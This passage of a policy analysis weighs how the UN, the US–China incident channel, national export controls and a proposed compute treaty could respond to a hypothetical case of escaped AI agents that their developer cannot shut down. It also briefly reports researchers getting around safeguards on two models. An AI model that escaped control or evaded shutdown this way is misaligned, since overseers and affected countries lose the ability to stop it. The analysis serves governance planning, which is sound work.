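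The panel could still be useful from the first day. Its members could explain to the Council's 15 ambassadors what the available records showed, which of the company's claims were plausible and what remained unknown. They could also compare reports from different countries and say publicly if these conflicted. This would especially help elected members without AI laboratories, who might otherwise have to choose between an American account and a Chinese one.

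The panel could not do the work of Blix's inspectors, because it has no right to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. It would have to rely on what companies, victims, evaluators and governments chose to give it. Its forty scientists have other jobs and may take a long time to agree on a text. The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI, so it could examine the company's agents but not a suspicion that an army was secretly directing them.

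Support for the panel among the permanent members is also uneven. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States among the two against. American officials could also cite Bengio's call for licensing as a reason to doubt his neutrality, even if the evidence supported him. Naming the panel in an emergency resolution could therefore cause the same trouble as the reference to WHO did in 2020. The drafters would do better to use the panel's findings to persuade Council members in private and leave its name out of the text.

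## What could be done if the Council is blocked?

If a permanent member vetoed a resolution for the running case, no other international body could order governments to disconnect the affected machines. The General Assembly and the Secretary-General could still ask them to, and the states with authority over the company and the computers could act on their own. Governments could also prepare the Council before a crisis, which would leave less to argue about during one.

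### An emergency session of the General Assembly

The Assembly adopted Resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, on 3 November 1950. The Soviet Union had returned to the Council that August and could again veto action on Korea, so the United States and its allies wanted a way around the veto. The resolution applies when the Council fails to act on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members". The Assembly then takes up the matter immediately and can recommend collective measures to UN members. It can recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The running case would most likely be labelled a threat to the peace, which would not be enough.

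If the Assembly is not already sitting, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from any nine Council members or a majority of UN members. No permanent member can veto the Council's request, because the vote on it is procedural. The debate that automatically follows a veto under Resolution 76/262 may not take place for two weeks.

The Assembly's first emergency session was on the Suez crisis in 1956. Britain and France, which were about to attack Egypt, vetoed two drafts in the Council on 30 October. The next day the Council called an emergency session over their opposition, and on 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire. Three days later it created the first armed UN peacekeeping force. The Assembly moved at a similar pace over Ukraine. Russia vetoed a draft on 25 February 2022, an emergency session opened on 28 February, and on 2 March the Assembly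 voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its troops.

Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly could not compel it to, because on peace and security the Assembly can only make recommendations. Even those need a two-thirds majority. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1962, in an opinion about who must pay for peacekeeping, that only the Council can require coercive action. So the Suez force could work only where governments accepted it. Egypt did, but Israel never allowed it on its side of the border. The force left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew its consent.

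The Assembly has also recommended sanctions. In May 1951 it asked all states to stop sending arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China and North Korea, whose troops were fighting UN forces. The Soviet Union took no part in the vote and went on supplying China. An embargo may still reduce an army's supplies when one large country ignores it, but if such a country stayed out of a campaign to remove AI agents, the agents could spread again from there.

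In the running case, the Assembly could recommend most of what the draft resolution would have ordered. Willing governments would gain political support for disconnecting businesses, and the Assembly could approve money for a technical team to visit any country that invited it. The Assembly could not oblige China to disconnect a machine or the United States to stop the company. Its recommendation also would not trigger section 5 of the American law on UN sanctions, which covers only Council decisions.

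If American diplomats block a draft in private talks by threatening a veto, its sponsors have no recorded veto to show that the Council has failed for lack of unanimity. They would do better to insist on a vote, even if they expect to lose it. The vote would also show other governments who was blocking the text and why.

### A letter from the Secretary-General

Secretaries-General have rarely invoked Article 99 explicitly to bring a threat to the Council's attention. António Guterres first did so on 6 December 2023, almost seven years after taking office, in a letter on the war in Gaza. He warned of a humanitarian catastrophe and repeated his appeal for a ceasefire.

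The letter quickly led to a Council vote. On 8 December, thirteen members voted for a draft resolution by the United Arab Emirates that demanded an immediate humanitarian ceasefire. Britain abstained, and the United States vetoed the draft. On 12 December the Assembly resumed an emergency session on Palestine and made the same demand by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions, but the fighting continued.

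Article 99 would probably add less in an AI emergency than its reputation suggests, since any affected government can ask for a meeting without it. It would be most useful if the only countries harmed were small ones that did not want to accuse the United States publicly. A letter from the Secretary-General could also set out the known facts neutrally before the United States and China settled on competing accounts. But the Secretary-General would need reliable information to write it, and a false alarm would damage the office. From 1 January 2027, the decision would fall to Guterres's successor.

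### Emergency platforms

In 2021 Secretary-General Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for shocks that hit many countries and sectors at once, and in March 2023 he explained how it would work. Governments would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it. The Secretary-General would then use it to bring together states, UN agencies, development banks, companies and independent experts for a limited period and press them for specific commitments. His examples included large-scale disruption in cyberspace, which fits the running case well.

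Several governments worried that the Secretary-General would gain too much discretion and intrude on states' own affairs. In the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement of September 2024, member states promised to strengthen the response to "complex global shocks" but did not grant the standing authority. They asked the Secretary-General to consider approaches "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. Because the Pact created no platform to activate, the Secretary-General would have to improvise one in an emergency, as Ban Ki-moon did with the Ebola mission in 2014.

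Even the full version of the platform would have had no power over an unwilling state. It would have been useful for putting the right people in contact on the first day, without waiting for a vote. These include the owners of the affected machines and the company's engineers, who have no seat in the Council or the Assembly.

### The US–China incident channel

The most important arrangement outside the UN is between the two governments that matter most in the running case. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The two governments agreed on the incident channel and the AI dialogue at their Washington summit less than a week later.

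*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which match closely except that the Chinese text refers to AI and the American one to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but someone will eventually have to decide which systems the channel covers.

Bessent added in November that each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, and that the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release. The dialogue would involve no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date for the channel.

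By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, without defining superintelligence. The United States had tightened controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said progress now depended on concrete action to carry out what the two leaders had agreed. The incident channel needs such action, because so far it consists mainly of announcements.

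One possible model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a line that is open around the clock. They have been useful largely because both sides agreed beforehand on what to report, such as missile launches, and in what format. An AI version would need a similar list, which might include agents running on computers in the other country, agents the developer cannot shut down, and any disruption of hospitals, power or payments.

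A channel also works only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Duty officers with a fixed procedure would be more likely to answer than ministers, who have to consider how a call will look.

In the running case, a working channel would deal with the most dangerous problem, that China might mistake an accident for an attack. An early American warning with technical details would be some evidence of good faith, and Chinese engineers could start looking for the agents within hours. Neither government would need a Council vote or a foreign inspector. But the other affected countries would be outside the arrangement and might learn of the danger only when their hospitals failed. Nothing announced so far obliges the government receiving an alert to act on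 it, or the government sending it to stop the company.

### Eighteen days in June

The US government showed in June 2026 how fast a company's home state can act. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told Bessent. About 24 hours later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

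Rasser (2026), who tells this story in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government had no trusted process for checking the evidence and no milder remedy available. It is still unclear whether anyone independent confirmed Amazon's findings, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The public explanations also differ. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* links the shutdown to a hacking incident connected to China. Other governments, whose citizens and companies lost access, had no say in the decision.

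The legal basis was also uncertain, because the government relied on export-control law, and the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The order also covered only foreign users, and Americans lost access because of how the company chose to comply. A government might need another law to stop a model from running on American servers for American users. Rasser proposes a US agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers designed for that purpose and mutual recognition of its findings by allies.

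The episode is encouraging for the running case because the US government went from a warning to an order in about a day, whereas a binding Council resolution might take two weeks to reach companies. The episode also shows that an administration can reject global governance of AI and still intervene drastically in an American company when it sees a threat to national security.

But Anthropic still controlled both models in June and could switch them off on its own servers. In the running case, a similar order would stop the company from starting new copies of its agents but would not shut down those already operating in China or on other people's machines. The US government would also have to be willing to issue the order, which is unlikely if it had vetoed a Council resolution because it did not want to stop the company.

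### Acting on another country's computers

Any government can disconnect infected machines on its own territory without the Council's approval, as far as its laws allow. Acting inside another country without its consent is much harder to justify. The Charter allows self-defence against an "armed attack", but an accident that nobody is directing is hard to classify as one.

A plea of necessity might work better. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, necessity can excuse a breach of international law if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the leaking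 oil, and no government protested.

Deleting agents remotely from a foreign data centre might meet the same test if the host government refused to act and the operation damaged nothing important. However, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. The United States might have the weakest claim, because an American company built the agents and the government arguably should have supervised that company. Yet American engineers would know best how to remove the agents. China or a smaller victim state could make the plea more easily. None of these states could use it to excuse an armed attack on a data centre.

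### Preparing the Council in advance

The UN routes are weak and the national ones uneven, so governments could also try to make the Council itself easier to use. In its study of the Council and AI, subtitled "Aware but Unwired", the NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that a new subsidiary body, or even a separate agenda item on AI, would require more agreement than the permanent members now have. It recommends adapting existing tools instead. The first two columns below list the five gaps the study identifies and their remedies, and the last two apply them to the running case.

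| Gap | Remedy | What it could do in the running case | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structured access to technical expertise | Recurring briefings on AI | Ambassadors would understand the first reports sooner | No right to see the company's records |
| AI is not consistently part of the Council's work on particular countries | Include AI risks in country analysis | Little, since the emergency did not grow out of a conflict on the agenda | Accidents in countries at peace |
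| Difficulty in attributing responsibility | Stronger use of expert bodies that monitor violations | Experts could help to tell an accident from an attack | Access to American and Chinese data centres |
| Unclear meaning of Article 39 for AI | Clarify when AI can amount to a threat to the peace | Members would spend less time on whether the Council may act | Each member's freedom to vote no |
| Slow use of AI in the Council's own work | More AI tools in prevention and peace operations | The UN might notice linked disruptions earlier | Nearly everything else |

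The study expects the last of these remedies to meet the least resistance, though it would also help the least. Clarifying Article 39 would help more, but governments that don't want the Council to deal with AI have good reason to leave the article's meaning unclear. Members could at least state their views in a debate, so that diplomats would have statements to quote in a crisis.

Recurring briefings are the easiest step. Whichever member holds the presidency can propose one each year without risking a veto. The UN's scientific panel could explain recent incidents, and members could practise responding to an invented one. But regular briefings can lapse. In November 2010 Britain introduced "horizon-scanning" sessions, at which a senior UN official regularly briefed the Council on emerging crises. Some members disliked hearing about countries that were not on the agenda, and within a few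 years the sessions had largely stopped.

Turnover on the Council makes this more likely. According to the Stimson Center, Slovenia initiated the joint statement of December 2025 with support from France, Denmark and Greece, and the four promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work. Slovenia left the Council the day the statement was issued. Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, after which only France will remain. Elected members that want the briefings to last would need to persuade their successors to continue them.

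### A resolution negotiated beforehand

Members could also draft most of an emergency resolution in advance. They could agree on a definition of an uncontrolled AI system, the exemption for hospitals, an appeals procedure for owners and a list of engineers acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. In a crisis they would add the facts, the duration and the names of the states with special duties. Similarly, the UN has had a model agreement on the legal status of its peacekeepers since 1990, which the Council often applies provisionally until the UN and the host country sign their own.

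There is a precedent for a promise about a future emergency. Resolution 984 of April 1995 dealt with a possible nuclear attack on a country that had given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, the Council recognised that its permanent members, all nuclear powers, would bring the matter to the Council immediately and seek help for the victim, including technical and medical assistance. All five voted for the resolution, which did not require them to support any particular measure and let them keep the veto.

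A similar text on AI could commit the permanent members to call a meeting within 24 hours of a confirmed loss of control, preserve evidence and share what others need to protect themselves. Much of this resembles what the United States has already discussed with China. The American objection to global governance would still be a serious obstacle, because a standing text looks more like a permanent rule than an emergency order does. France and some elected members could keep an unofficial draft up to date without asking the Council to adopt it. The draft would not bind anyone, but it would save days of writing in an emergency.

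Negotiating early has drawbacks too. Before an emergency, governments have time to argue about chips, open models and military AI, and could end up with a weaker text than they would write under pressure. Drafters might also wrongly predict what the emergency will look like. A model text should therefore be short and easy to change, with the technical details in an annex that experts revise every year.

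### A treaty body with its own inspectors

The most ambitious preparation would be a treaty with an organisation to enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until it could proceed safely. The treaty would ban new AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

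To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and prohibit groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. States that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of their work on superintelligence.

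Under this design, Russia, France and Britain would have no veto over the agreement's decisions unless they joined its council. It would also give inspectors a right of entry and a record of where powerful chips are. If agents escaped, investigators could use that record to identify many of the places to look. But neither the United States nor China could be outvoted in a council of two, so action in the running case would still require both to agree. People could also keep using existing models, and agents built on them could escape without anyone breaking the training limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

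A treaty body could also refer cases to the Security Council, as the IAEA does when a state breaks its nuclear safeguards obligations. A referral gives the Council an official finding from specialists, which neither an AI company nor a rival government can supply, but it does not secure the votes needed to act. The IAEA's board referred North Korea in February 2003, but China opposed pressure on its neighbour, and the Council did not impose Chapter VII sanctions on the country until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.
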